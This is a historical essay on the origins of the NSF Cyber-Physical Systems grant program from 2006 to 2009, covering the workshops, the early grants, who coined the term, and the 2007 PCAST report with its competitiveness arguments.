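# How the NSF Cyber-Physical Systems program began, 2006 to 2009

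## Embedded-systems research at NSF and the new term

The Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds university research across most of science and engineering. In a cyber-physical system, networked computers built into a physical or engineered system monitor, coordinate and control it. Common examples are cars, aircraft, power grids and hospital equipment. NSF took the program's first proposals in February 2009 and had about $30 million to award in that competition.

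The program started quickly, and the people involved left documents at each step. In 2004 NSF funded this kind of work under the heading of embedded and hybrid systems. Less than five years later, cyber-physical systems (CPS) had its own program. NSF had put almost $150 million into CPS projects by 2013, according to *An Overview and Some Challenges in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kim and Kumar, 2013). It was still issuing new versions of the call in fiscal year 2025.

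The main dates are these:

- November 23, 2004: first deadline under the National Science Foundation's *Computer Systems Research (CSR)* solicitation, NSF 04-609, which has an area for embedded and hybrid systems.
- February 2006: NITRD (2006), the federal program that coordinates computing research, sets out its plans for dependable software without using the word "cyber-physical".
- October 16–17, 2006: NSF holds a workshop on cyber-physical systems in Austin, Texas.
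- January 17, 2007: deadline under a new CSR solicitation, NSF 07-504, with CPS as one of its themes.
- August 2007: the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) puts computing connected with the physical world among its top research priorities.
- April 23, 2008: deadline under National Science Foundation solicitation NSF 08-538, which expands the CPS theme inside CSR.
- April 24, 2008: Jeannette Wing, the head of NSF's computing directorate, addresses a CPS summit in St. Louis with a talk titled *Cyber-Physical Systems Research Charge* (2008).
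- February 27, 2009: deadline under the National Science Foundation's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* solicitation, NSF 08-611, the first for a separate program.

### How NSF makes a funding area

NSF is divided into directorates, each covering a broad field. The two relevant here are Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) and Engineering (ENG). Directorates contain divisions, which run programs. A program director manages all or part of a program. NSF invites proposals on a subject by publishing a solicitation, which describes the research it wants, the funding available, and the deadline.

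The National Science Foundation's *Computer Systems Research (CSR)* solicitation for the fiscal 2007 competition, NSF 07-504, attributes its new themes to meetings and discussions among computing researchers, program directors and CISE management. A program director who wanted a new theme therefore had a good reason to hold workshops.

Under NSF 04-609, at least three outside experts review each proposal, by mail or as a panel. The program director chooses them, though the applicant may suggest people to use or to avoid. They judge the proposal on its intellectual merit and on its broader impacts, such as its value for teaching, and each recommends funding it or turning it down. The program director considers their advice but need not follow it, then makes a recommendation to the division director. NSF tries to reach that decision within six months. A separate grants office then checks the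 business side, and only an officer there can commit the money. Researchers can submit proposals for workshops and small exploratory grants at any time, provided they have talked to a program director first.

Other agencies were also interested in this research. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) brought together 13 agencies, of which NSF was the largest funder. One of its coordinating groups, High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS), covers software that must be dependable. Its members in 2006 included NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department's research offices. The Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration also took part. These two regulators must decide whether to certify aircraft and medical devices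 as safe enough to use, and in NITRD's 2006 plan HCSS aimed at systems that are "certifiably and inherently dependable". The group coordinates plans and joint workshops, while the individual agencies award grants.

### What NSF already funded

The CSR program of 2004 had four areas. Three dealt with operating systems, large-scale computing and performance analysis, and the fourth was Embedded and Hybrid Systems. An embedded system is a computer built into a device to control it, such as the controller in a pacemaker. A hybrid system mixes continuous change, such as a falling temperature, with discrete steps, such as a heater switching on.

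In its 2004 solicitation, NSF complained that embedded systems relied on decades-old technology and often worked as closed, single units, while future ones would have to connect with one another over wide areas. It wanted researchers to develop a common theory for machines in which computing and physical processes affect each other, and the technology to build reliable ones. The work would draw on control theory, real-time scheduling (making sure tasks finish by their deadlines) and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design.

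Helen Gill had both NSF and interagency roles. National Science Foundation solicitation 04-609 lists Gill, a program director in the Computer and Network Systems division of CISE, as one of three officials responsible for CSR. The title slide of *From Vision to Reality*, a talk Gill gave to a transportation workshop in November 2008, also lists Gill as co-chair of HCSS.

The two jobs overlapped in substance. In February 2006 the HCSS agencies wanted to replace existing operating systems, middleware (software that links programs together) and virtual machines with something fit for safety-critical use. The new CPS theme in NSF 07-504 opened with almost the same criticism, describing the technology under real-time systems as "a chaotic mix" of those three, and invited researchers to rethink it. Gill was again one of the three officials listed. The documents do not show who drafted the theme,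 but much of its content was on the HCSS agenda before the new name appeared there.

### What the term meant

In slides from November 2008, Gill defined a cyber-physical system as a physical, biological or engineered system with a "computational core" that integrates, monitors or controls its operations. The "cyber" part is computation, communication and control, which proceed in discrete logical steps. The "physical" part obeys the laws of physics and runs in continuous time. Gill also wrote that networks link the components at every scale, that computing is deeply embedded in every physical component, possibly even in the materials, and that the core usually has to respond in real time. Most of this was already in NSF 07-504, but the inclusion of biological systems was new.

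Gill also listed what cyber-physical systems are not:

- desktop computing
- "traditional, post-hoc embedded/real-time systems"
- "today's sensor nets", meaning networks of small measuring devices

In Gill's account, engineers had traditionally added computing "post-hoc", after designing the machine, and treated computers as parts to buy off the shelf. Gill wanted them to design the two together.

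A car's collision avoidance shows why that might matter. Gill's slides put collision-avoidance radar among the "add-ons" of the cars of the day. The radar measures the gap to an obstacle, software decides whether to brake, and braking changes the next measurement. Suppose the car travels at speed *v*, the software takes a time *t* to act, and the brakes then slow the car at a steady rate *a*. The distance it needs to stop is

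*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

For example, if a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, the second term is 60 metres. If the radar detects a stationary truck 70 metres ahead, the car can travel another 10 metres, which takes a third of a second, before it must brake. If the software acts in 0.1 seconds, the car stops with 7 metres to spare. If it takes 0.5 seconds, the car hits the truck at about 31 km/h, even though the software made the right decision.

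A programmer who checks only the decision will find nothing wrong, and a brake engineer who checks only the physics cannot know *t*. The deadline also depends on the road, so one team cannot give the other a fixed number. On a wet road, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop after the brakes come on. No software is fast enough at 70 metres, so the design needs a longer-range sensor or a lower speed.

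Ordinary programming tools are little help with this, since no widely used programming language has timing in its semantics, as Kim and Kumar point out. In a 2011 chapter, Baheti and Gill described the industrial habit that results. Engineers design the control system apart from the hardware and software that will run it, then tune it ad hoc, and in cars the parts come from different vendors with their own software. (Kishan Baheti was a program director on the engineering side of NSF.)

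### Who coined it

Gill is usually credited with coining the term "cyber-physical systems", largely on the basis of accounts by Edward Lee, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. Lee (2015) wrote in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the term "emerged around 2006", when Gill coined it. Seshia's *Explorations in Cyber-Physical Systems Education* gives the same account, with 2006 as the year. Seshia and Lee taught a course and wrote a textbook together, so their accounts are hardly independent. Lee was also writing about nine years after the event, and Seshia at least fifteen. *Towards Topology-Free Programming for Cyber-Physical Systems with Process-Oriented Paradigm* credits Gill too, but relies on Lee.

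Lee spoke on a panel at the Austin workshop in October 2006, but when he defined the term in *What are Cyber-Physical Systems?* (2007), he did not say where it came from.

The survey *Differential Privacy Techniques for Cyber Physical Systems* (2018) gives a different account, in which unnamed researchers in hybrid, control and real-time systems coined the term around 2006.

The dated documents narrow down when the term was introduced but do not establish who introduced it. The earliest firm use is in the title of the Austin workshop, whose program is on the CPS community's website as CPS-VO's *NSF Workshop on Cyber-Physical Systems*. The program lists Gill as an NSF sponsor and one of the opening speakers. *Classification of cyber-physical production systems applications* (2018) likewise traces the first definition its authors could find to a 2006 NSF workshop. Gill's slides list a second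 event with the term in its title, an HCSS workshop that began on November 30, 2006. The next document is NSF 07-504, with proposals due in January 2007. Its revision notes present the themes as new since the previous year's call, National Science Foundation solicitation NSF 05-629.

The HCSS plan of February 2006 covers the same topics but doesn't use the term, so the phrase probably entered official use between February and October 2006. The term's absence from one document is weak evidence, and people may have been using it in meetings for some time before then. By the fiscal 2009 edition, NITRD had included "cyber-physical (IT-enabled) systems" in the HCSS group's official description.

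On present evidence, Gill probably coined the term, though this rests on the word of a well-placed colleague. The rival account doesn't rule it out, since Gill worked with the researchers it credits. Gill did not claim the term in the 2008 slides or explain its origin in the 2011 chapter with Baheti. If Gill has told the story, it was most likely in *CPS: The First Five Years* (2013), a retrospective talk to CPS researchers.

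### Old work under a new name?

Some people soon suspected that the new term was a label for raising money. In the abstract of an invited talk at the Design Automation Conference, *Cyber-Physical Systems: A Rehash or A New Intellectual Challenge?*, Lee called CPS a "buzzword du jour", conceded that many of its elements were familiar, and asked whether it was "just a rehash of old problems designed to attract new funding". Kowalewski, Rumpe and Stollenwerk, writing from Germany, also used the word "buzzword" in *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014).

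Much evidence supports the charge. Kim and Kumar trace the combination of computing, communication and control back to anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, and Lee himself traces the idea to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics from the same period. Seshia writes that he and Lee regard "CPS" and "embedded systems" as "essentially equivalent" terms that stress different features of the same systems. Their Berkeley course on CPS was called "Introduction to Embedded Systems". Europe was putting €3 billion into a comparable effort, ARTEMIS, for 2007 to 2013, and Gill described it in her own slides as an embedded systems investment.

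Lee replied in the talk that CPS severely strains methods that had worked well separately in computing and in the rest of engineering. In his 2015 article, he argued more fully that the problem lies in the models. Engineers describe physical motion with differential equations, and programmers describe computation with step-by-step programs. Each kind of model is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same behavior, but a combination of the two may not be. In the car, the equation gives one path for each moment of braking and the program gives one decision for each radar reading, but neither determines when the brakes come on. The combined model therefore allows several outcomes, including a stop and a crash. Lee concluded that the field needs its own models.

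That is a good argument that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show whether the problem was new to NSF. To judge that, one can compare the 2004 description of Embedded and Hybrid Systems with Gill's slides.

| | Embedded and Hybrid Systems, 2004 | Gill, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | interacting physical and computational systems | physical, biological and engineered systems with a computational core |
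| Mathematics | discrete and continuous together | discrete "cyber" and continuous "physical" parts, tightly integrated |
| Networks | open systems, widely distributed | components networked at every scale |
| Dependability | guarantees of timing, reliability and security | dependable operation, certified in some cases |
| Examples | hearing aids, cars, power grid, aviation | medical devices, cars, power grid, aviation, robotic manufacturing, materials |

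The overlap is large and includes the point on which Lee relied, since NSF was already asking for unified foundations for the physical and the computational in 2004. Gill excluded "traditional" embedded systems from CPS, but the 2004 text had criticized those systems too. The exclusion therefore separates CPS much more from what industry was building than from what NSF's embedded-systems area was funding. As further evidence of the overlap, NSF placed the expanded CPS theme inside a core area called Embedded, Hybrid, and Critical Systems in 2008.

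The differences are mainly in scope. The 2004 area was part of a systems software program, and its aim was better computing for physical machines. By 2008 Gill wanted the physical side, including its materials, to be open to redesign too, over 10 to 20 years. The slides also include a plan from Wing to find principles common to cars, aircraft, medicine and energy, apply them in new sectors, and "build a new CPS community". "Renamed" is a largely fair description of what happened to the research topics. But the plan to bring in engineers from all those sectors went beyond anything in the 2004 text, and a name that did not belong to computer science alone would have helped. These documents do not show whether Gill or anyone else at NSF chose the name with money in mind.

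## Workshops and exploratory grants, 2004 to 2007

To fund CPS as one field, NSF needed evidence that pacemakers, airliners and power grids raise the same technical problem. In December 2003, researchers in real-time computing discussed "physical computing systems" at a workshop. It is the earliest entry in *Related Workshops*, a list on the website of ICCPS, a CPS research conference. From 2004, the HCSS agencies consulted individual industries.

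### Medical devices, aviation and industrial control

Each time, the agencies used a planning meeting to pick topics and a larger national meeting to discuss them. The organizers then wrote a report, which was meant to include a roadmap of research priorities. The dates and sponsors below come from Gill's 2008 slides and, for medical devices, from NITRD's *Call for Position Papers* (2005).

| | Planning meeting | National meeting | Sponsors |
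|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | November 16–17, 2004, Arlington | June 2–3, 2005, Philadelphia | NSF, Food and Drug Administration, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), NITRD's coordination office |
| Aviation software | November 9–10, 2005, Seattle | October 5–6, 2006, Alexandria, Virginia | NSF, Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, Federal Aviation Administration |
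| Industrial control ("Beyond SCADA") | March 14–15, 2006, Washington | November 8–9, 2006, Pittsburgh | NSF, NIST, NSA |

Only NSF sponsored all three. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems let operators monitor and control power grids, pipelines and water supplies remotely.

The medical meetings are an example of this pattern. At the planning meeting, sixty people, including doctors, nurses, software engineers and officials, chose eight topics. HCSS then invited position papers of up to three pages. Each had to name the main challenges and research needs and outline a roadmap for the next 5 to 10 years. HCSS used the papers to decide whom to invite to the workshop in Philadelphia. NSF supported the workshop with a $49,000 award to the University of Pennsylvania, and the participants' report followed in 2006.

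In a 2009 commentary on that report, NITRD described the problem in an operating room. A patient is connected to several devices, each with its own closed design, and a clinician has to watch them all and combine the readings. Linking the devices would help, but ad hoc links between machines designed to work separately can have unintended results, so certifying each device is "necessary, but not sufficient".

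Aviation and the power grid had versions of the same problem, in which parts that work correctly alone can fail together. The program in CPS-VO's *Workshop on Aviation Software Systems* includes a talk by two Pratt & Whitney engineers titled "Certification by Composition?" Another speaker called predictable timing "a must" for avionics. In the power grid, protective equipment trips in response to local measurements. Gill's slides connect this with the cascading blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe.

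HCSS agencies with no medical mission took part in the medical work because, in NITRD's words, its research challenges were "similar, if not identical" to their own. The evidence supports this claim for software and certification, but less strongly for the physical side. The medical group wanted detailed models of organs and patients, which airlines would not need. Nine of the 33 position papers in CPS-VO's *National Meeting on Beyond SCADA* have titles about security, which was a much smaller concern among the eight medical topics. Gill did not assume that the fields shared everything either, and in 2008 asked transportation researchers to look for the "60% common" science and technology.

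Some of the agreement may also reflect who organized the meetings, since people who study embedded software and control are likely to notice problems of that kind in any field. Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the 2005 medical workshop, with George Pappas, Janos Sztipanovits, Doug Schmidt and Shankar Sastry. Sastry also opened the Pittsburgh meeting and wrote its report, *Networked Embedded Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, with Bruce Krogh and Marija Ilic. Krogh and all five organizers of the medical workshop helped organize the Austin workshop.

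### The Austin workshop

On October 16 and 17, 2006, NSF brought the industries together under the new name. Insup Lee and Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University co-chaired the meeting, and all 13 members of the program committee came from universities. Of the four NSF sponsors, Gill and Wei Zhao, the director of the Computer and Network Systems division, were from CISE. Kishan Baheti and the division director Usha Varshney were from Electrical and Communications Systems, a division of ENG. The engineering directorate was therefore involved about two years before NSF issued a joint solicitation.

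The CPS-VO program began with two academic panels. Sztipanovits moderated the first, whose panelists, Alan Burns, Seth Goldstein, Edward Lee and Wayne Wolf, mostly worked on computing. Krogh moderated the second, which focused more on control theory, with Panos Antsaklis, John Baras, Munther Dahleh, Bruce McMillin and Mark Spong. After lunch, James Truchard of National Instruments, a maker of measurement equipment, spoke about programming systems that contain many different processors. National Instruments also paid for dinner.

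On the second morning, Harvey Rubin of the University of Pennsylvania asked how much biological and computer systems could each help in designing the other. An industry panel followed, with speakers from General Motors, Ford, Microsoft Research, United Technologies Research Center and Meta Command Systems.

Participants spent most of the remaining time in five working groups. Three covered uses: transportation, "tele-physical" services, and critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The fourth covered the computing systems that supported these uses, and the fifth covered scientific theory and teaching. The groups first discussed problems and needs, then refined a list of research challenges and a roadmap, and finally planned a written report. The organizers' slogan, "Globally Virtual, Locally Physical," described systems whose sensors and machines act locally while control runs across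 a network.

Edward Lee's position paper, *Are Computing Foundations Adequate?*, made the most fundamental complaint, that the abstractions of computing and networking were holding the technology back. In the physical world time never stops and many things happen at once, but these abstractions include neither fact, so a program can run correctly and still act too late. If Lee is right, faster processors and better testing will not be enough, and researchers have to change the way people write programs.

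In November 2008, Gill's slides still listed the workshop's report as a draft. By then NSF had held two competitions with a CPS theme and issued the call for a third.

### Platforms and composition

Six weeks after the Austin workshop, on November 30 and December 1, 2006, HCSS held a national workshop in Alexandria on high-confidence software platforms, the layers of software between an application and the hardware. Rajkumar and Schmidt led the workshop. In NITRD's *Call for Position Papers* (2006), HCSS proposed restructuring real-time operating systems, virtual machines and middleware into a sound base for CPS.

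A real-time operating system shares a processor among programs that have deadlines. Suppose a car's brake program needs 4 milliseconds of processor time and must finish within 10. A stability-control program from another supplier needs 8 milliseconds and must finish within 20. Each supplier tests its own program and finds nothing wrong. The carmaker then puts both on one processor and gives stability control priority. If they start together, the brake program waits 8 milliseconds and finishes after 12, 2 milliseconds too late.

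Reversing the priorities would fix this pair, but a carmaker with dozens of programs would have to check the timing again after every change. The carmaker could instead reserve half the processor for each program, in short alternating time slices. The brake program then finishes in about 8 milliseconds and stability control in about 16, whatever the other program does. Each program runs as if it had a slower processor to itself, which is a form of virtualization. The harder research question is how to do the same for networks, memory and power, and prove that it works.

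CPS-VO's *HCSP-CPS agenda* lists 56 people in three groups covering architecture and virtualization, the assembly of services, and programming. The last hour was for planning "next steps" with NSF and NITRD's coordination office.

NSF then held a one-day roundtable with companies in Arlington on May 17, 2007. CPS-VO's *NSF Industry Round-Table on Cyber-Physical Systems* lists it under defense, energy, health care and transportation. A second medical workshop, held in Boston in June, covered "plug-and-play" devices, which work together when a hospital connects them.

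NSF gave Vanderbilt University $49,179 for a workshop in Arlington on July 9 and 10, which continued the platforms work. The workshop was about composition, which means building a system from parts so that engineers can work out how the whole will behave from what they know about each part. The organizers again promised a report to help shape national research spending.

### The first grants

The first grants for CPS under that name were Small Grants for Exploratory Research. Three of their abstracts begin with the same sentence about a CPS "vision" that the Computer and Network Systems division was developing.

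One grant of $150,000, from the fiscal 2006 budget, went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a study of the mismatch between computing and physical time, starting in October 2006. The recipient was presumably Edward Lee, a Berkeley professor whose position paper shares two sentences with NSF's abstract for the grant. Another grant funded both research on virtualization and the Austin workshop.

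The third, CNS-0714576, gave Carnegie Mellon $149,220 for February 2007 to January 2009. According to NSF, the grant was meant to turn the workshops and discussions into a consolidated statement of research needs and a research agenda. It made one university responsible for combining reports that different groups had written for different industries. The Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon grants and the awards for the 2005 medical workshop and the 2007 composition workshop totaled $397,399. Gill was the program officer for all four.

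Open competition began with NSF 07-504, the CSR solicitation for fiscal 2007. CPS was one of its three themes. The others were the integration of computing with live data collection, and the use of virtual machines to manage computer configurations. In the CPS theme, the National Science Foundation wanted researchers to "completely re-think" the real-time operating system, and it invited proposals on three topics:

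- **Architecture and virtualization:** system software that engineers can configure for each use and that stays open, safe and secure.
- **Composition and integration:** tools for combining software services so that the process itself produces evidence for certification.
- **Cyber-physical challenge systems:** a small number of projects on radically new systems, for example in medicine, materials, transportation or chemical processing.

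The first two topics closely match the agenda of the platforms workshop, but that workshop almost certainly did not shape them, because it ended less than seven weeks before the deadline of January 17, 2007. It is less clear whether the solicitation came before the Austin workshop, because the archived copy has no posting date. Its number belongs to fiscal 2007, which began on October 1, 2006, so NSF probably published it that autumn. Either way, the agencies had chosen the operating system as a target before the community finished discussing it.

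NSF expected to make 20 to 30 awards across the three themes, each worth $200,000 to $400,000 over one or two years. These would total $4 million to $12 million, or 14% to 43% of the $28 million program. NSF set no separate amount for the CPS theme. An equal split would have given it roughly 7 to 10 awards and $1.3 million to $4 million. The first separate CPS competition, two years later, had about $30 million.

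The individual winners are hard to trace. A project list on CPS-VO includes "CSR-CPS: Ph.D. Student Forum on Cyber-Physical Systems", under Stephen Goddard of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. The title has the labels that NSF 07-504 required, but the list gives no year, and the award could instead date from fiscal 2008, when CSR also had a CPS theme.

In slides, Gill called the 2007 theme a "seedling". NSF could change CSR's themes every year, so if few good proposals arrived, it could drop CPS after spending a few million dollars. It could also use short projects to test ideas before paying for large ones.

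However, the theme was much narrower than the Austin workshop. Working groups in Austin had discussed transportation and infrastructure, while most of the theme was about system software, in a program that CISE ran alone. A mechanical engineer with an idea for a new kind of vehicle could apply only under the challenge-systems topic, and a grant of at most $400,000 over two years would not go far towards building one. The theme could therefore reasonably test whether software researchers had ideas about CPS, but it was a poor way to find out whether engineers would join them.

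### The risk in asking specialists

HCSS asked people who could expect to benefit from new funding whether the country needed more research in their field. Some of the questions also assumed the answer. The University of Pennsylvania's *Breakout Sessions* (2004), for example, asked the medical planning groups why existing technologies could not produce the software for future devices. Before the participants had met, HCSS promised in its 2006 platforms call to document "the consensus of the community."

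At least one participant openly expected the Pittsburgh meeting to lead to a solicitation. In *The Future of National Distributed Control Systems*, Manges described going there to show that wireless had a place in dependable systems, and arguing for ways to measure performance. Manges expected "the solicitation that will be coming out of this workshop" to include such measures. Similarly, the problem in Edward Lee's position paper was also the subject of the Berkeley grant. This does not make Lee wrong, since researchers normally seek money for problems they think are important, but it does make the number of experts who agreed weak evidence of need.

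People with less to gain provided better evidence. Nurses and doctors helped choose the medical topics. Engineers from Boeing and Honeywell spoke at the aviation meeting, as did officials from the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify aircraft whether or not NSF funds research. Their participation supports the claim that certification was in trouble. It is weaker support for the case for a new academic field. The Austin meeting, which was about that field, listed no speaker from a regulator in its program. The HCSS agencies had commissioned a National Academies study of dependable software in 2003, but it was not published until October 2007, nine months after the deadline for the first CPS proposals.

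## The 2007 presidential advisory report

At the workshops, support for CPS research came mostly from people who already worked on the problem. It then gained support from PCAST, the president's science advisory council, which consisted largely of company executives and university leaders. In August 2007, the council sent President Bush *Leadership Under Challenge*, a review of federal computing research that listed computing systems connected to the physical world first among its technical priorities.

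### Why PCAST wrote it

PCAST set out to assess the NITRD program, not to study CPS. Laws of 1991 and 1998 required an independent committee to assess the program periodically and, in particular, to judge whether its parts were in balance and whether it was helping the United States keep its lead in computing. The last full assessment was in 1999. An executive order gave PCAST the job in September 2005, and it began work in 2006.

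Daniel Reed, who directed a computing institute in North Carolina, and George Scalise, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, co-chaired the review. They drew on a technical advisory group of 62 experts from universities and industry, who answered a questionnaire and took part in briefings. PCAST also held panels in Silicon Valley, Chicago and Washington, and met officials from the NITRD agencies. The report does not list the experts, so it is impossible to tell how many worked on embedded systems.

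No document shows who proposed CPS to PCAST. In the report's acknowledgements, PCAST thanked unnamed agency representatives for information but did not mention Gill. The one clear trace of the HCSS workshops is in a chapter on how NITRD works, where PCAST described the series and wrote that HCSS had started it "to draw national attention" to the problem.

The agencies had other ways to give the reviewers their views. Staff from NITRD's own coordination office organized the review's meetings and helped draft the report. The office's director, Christopher Greer, later told the House science committee that NITRD had given the reviewers briefings and written material.

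PCAST approved draft recommendations in April 2007. The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories and which Reed then chaired, described the meeting in *PCAST Approves Draft IT R&D Recommendations*. The draft already listed systems connected with the physical world first and called for a federal plan. The word "cyber-physical" does not appear in this account, so someone may have added it between April and August, or the association may have left it out.

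The most likely explanation is that HCSS officials or the coordination staff brought the subject to PCAST. If so, when those officials later cited PCAST as an outside authority, they were citing a view that was partly their own. But PCAST still had to choose their subject over others with far more funding. For fiscal 2008 the agencies had requested about $1.3 billion for high-end computing and $146 million for HCSS. Reed's own field, high-performance computing, was not in the favored group.

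### What PCAST recommended

PCAST named eight areas that deserved priority. As new money became available, four of them were to receive "disproportionately larger funding increases", because progress there would do most for important applications and for computing itself:

- NIT systems connected with the physical world (NIT stands for networking and information technology)
- software
- data, data stores and data streams
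- networking

High-end computing, security, human-computer interaction and the social sciences made up the rest.

PCAST wrote that the physical-world systems were "also called embedded, engineered, or cyber-physical systems", and in the paragraphs that followed it mostly used "cyber-physical". In its formal finding, it returned to the longer physical-world name and said that these systems "are now a national priority for Federal R&D" and that engineers needed better ways to develop them.

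PCAST then set out six goals for research:

- a scientific basis and shared principles for designing, building and operating such systems
- models that combine knowledge from computing, engineering, physics and biology
- a modern framework for real-time control
- rigorous design and testing methods that build in certification, so that approval is faster and cheaper
- testbeds for trying out designs
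- standards based on research

Anyone who had attended the HCSS workshops would have recognized most of this list, above all the goal on certification.

PCAST's main recommendation was that the NITRD Subcommittee, the senior officials who coordinate the program, write and carry out a federal plan for research across agencies. PCAST added that agencies should "strengthen existing programs or create new ones that cross disciplinary boundaries". It did not ask NSF by name for a CPS program.

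The report was advisory and provided no funding. It stated that PCAST's recommendations were not administration policy, and Congress still had to fund each agency separately. Scalise told the April meeting that the reviewers lacked the information to judge whether the $3.1 billion a year for NITRD was enough. By contrast, the 1999 review had called for $1.37 billion more over five years, and the Computing Research Association credited it with helping to create an NSF program that more than doubled CISE's budget.

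The report also did not start NSF's work on CPS, since proposals under NSF 07-504 had been due seven months earlier. PCAST complained that federal research had too many small, short projects within single disciplines. This criticism applied to the NSF 07-504 competition, in which CISE had offered CPS researchers only small, short grants, without ENG's participation. An official who wanted larger grants and a second directorate could find more support in that general complaint than in the report's two pages or so on CPS.

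### The "#1 Priority"

In April 2008, Wing showed the report's cover to the CPS summit in St. Louis beside the words "#1 Priority: Cyber-Physical Systems" and "Our lives depend on them." In July, the briefing paper for a House Committee on Science and Technology hearing also described CPS as PCAST's "top recommendation" for new research investment (*Oversight of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program*, 2008).

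The order of the list gives this reading some support. Physical-world systems came first in April and again in August, although data and networking changed places in between. The order was not alphabetical, and Reed kept it in a numbered list in a blog post, *PCAST, NITRD and the Future* (2007). A reader who saw "(1) NIT systems connected with the physical world" could reasonably conclude that PCAST cared most about these systems.

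Neither PCAST nor Reed ranked the four favored areas against one another. PCAST called CPS a "national priority", but it used the same phrase for software and data. The 1999 reviewers had put software research above other subjects, asking the government to make it "an absolute priority". PCAST quoted that advice in 2007 and regretted that the government had not followed it, but wrote nothing similar about CPS. It described "the most critical need" as shifting federal money towards larger, longer and more ambitious projects in general.

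Gill was more careful than Wing. Gill's November 2008 slides describe CPS as one of four areas "designated as having the highest priority", which is close to what PCAST wrote. *CPS Readings*, on the ICCPS conference website, is looser and says the report highlighted the "utmost importance" of CPS for American industry. Wing's version, from a talk meant to recruit researchers, was a mild exaggeration, and "one of the top four" would have been accurate.

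### The argument from competitiveness

PCAST argued for CPS partly on grounds of safety and partly on grounds of trade. It warned that competition for CPS markets would intensify over the next decade, and pointed to Europe's ARTEMIS program. According to PCAST, governments and companies would together put 5.4 billion euros, or more than $7 billion, into ARTEMIS between 2007 and 2013. The program's goal was "world leadership in intelligent electronic systems" by 2016.

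That does not match the 3 billion euros in Gill's slides, and neither source explains the difference. The slides present the 3 billion as the size of the whole program, with public and private money each covering about half. If it was actually only one of those halves, the total would be about 6 billion, which is near PCAST's number. The plans may also have shrunk between the two dates. Both figures were for planned spending, most of which had not happened yet.

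Even the lower figure supports the argument. If governments were to pay half, European public spending would be roughly $280 million a year based on Gill's total, at PCAST's exchange rate, and $500 million based on PCAST's total. The HCSS request for fiscal 2008 was $146 million. HCSS and ARTEMIS did not cover exactly the same research, so the comparison is loose, but Europe was apparently planning to spend considerably more.

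The other half of the argument was about what companies were already paying for. At the July 2008 hearing, the committee asked Don Winter, a vice president at Boeing, to comment on PCAST's advice about CPS. In *Statement of Mr. Don C. Winter*, Winter (2008) gave figures showing how computing had come to dominate the cost of developing an airliner. Gill used these figures in November, along with figures for cars from a 2005 study for the European Commission.

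| | Earlier | At the time | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS share of aircraft development cost (Winter) | under 10%, 1970s and 1980s | nearly half | 50% or more, next generation |
| Electronics share of car cost (Gill) | 16%, 1990 | 52%, 2003 | 56%, 2010 |
| Electronics share of car cost (Winter) | not given | about 30% | not given |

The two figures for cars conflict. Winter's 30% comes in a passage about what American carmakers had reported at NSF's industry roundtable in May 2007, four years after the date of Gill's 52%. The studies may have counted different things as electronics, or different kinds of car, but neither Winter nor Gill defined "electronics". For aircraft, Winter described the cost of *developing* a new model, including testing and certification. Gill's slide shortens this to "cost", so the figure looks like a share of the price of each plane.

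Winter's figures for software size need similar caution because they include rough projections. The Boeing 747-400 of the late 1980s carried about 10 megabytes of software, and the 777 of the early 1990s carried about 100. Winter expected the 787 to need at least a hundred times as much as the 777. The 777 had around 10 million lines of code, so a hundredfold increase would give the 787 a billion, but Winter elsewhere gave that number for aircraft still further in the future.

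A rising share of cost shows that a technology matters to an industry, but not that the United States was falling behind or that the government should pay for the research. Winter's argument for government funding was that Boeing did not expect the commercial software industry to invest much in the problem, because aircraft software must meet deadlines, survive attacks and satisfy regulators, and few aircraft are sold compared with office computers. Aerospace companies had tried separately, within their own budgets, and the work was too fragmented. Carmakers at the roundtable had said the worst difficulties came from interactions between parts from different suppliers, which no supplier can easily solve alone.

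Winter made a reasonable case for shared research but had an obvious interest in it. Winter managed more than $300 million a year in research and development at Boeing and had already helped plan a CPS research agenda with people from universities and industry. Boeing proposed to contribute "challenge problems and in-kind participation". Winter, PCAST and the committee's briefing paper all put ARTEMIS at over $7 billion, in nearly the same words. The three mentions came within a year and probably from one source.

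### What became of the federal plan

The NITRD Subcommittee was responsible for writing the federal plan for CPS. By July 2008, its co-chairs were Greer and Wing, according to *Statement of Dr. Christopher L. Greer* (Greer, 2008). The official who told researchers that CPS was the first priority therefore also helped lead the subcommittee.

In November 2007 the subcommittee decided to first write a strategic plan for the whole of NITRD, as PCAST had also recommended. Greer told the House Committee on Science and Technology that a point-by-point reply to PCAST would follow once that plan was complete, and that plans for individual areas would be developed towards the end of the process. The target date for the overall plan was June 2009.

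Work on other subjects moved faster than work on CPS. *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (Figliola, 2009) listed the main NITRD reports for Congress in May 2009. They included a federal plan for networking from September 2008 and a strategy for digital data from January 2009. The only one on CPS was an HCSS report on medical devices, which dealt with one industry. The networking plan got an early start because the president's science adviser had ordered it in January 2007 and wanted a draft within three months. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone at that level gave a similar order for CPS.

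The overall strategic plan was late too. NITRD had a draft in 2010, but the final version, NITRD (2012), came three years after the target. In April 2011, an interagency group on CPS sent the White House science office a white paper, NITRD's *Winning the Future with Science and Technology for 21st Century Smart Systems* (2011). The group adopted PCAST's six goals of 2007 and proposed some early projects, a joint research institute and a "long range action plan". These proposals suggest that the federal plan did not exist at the time.

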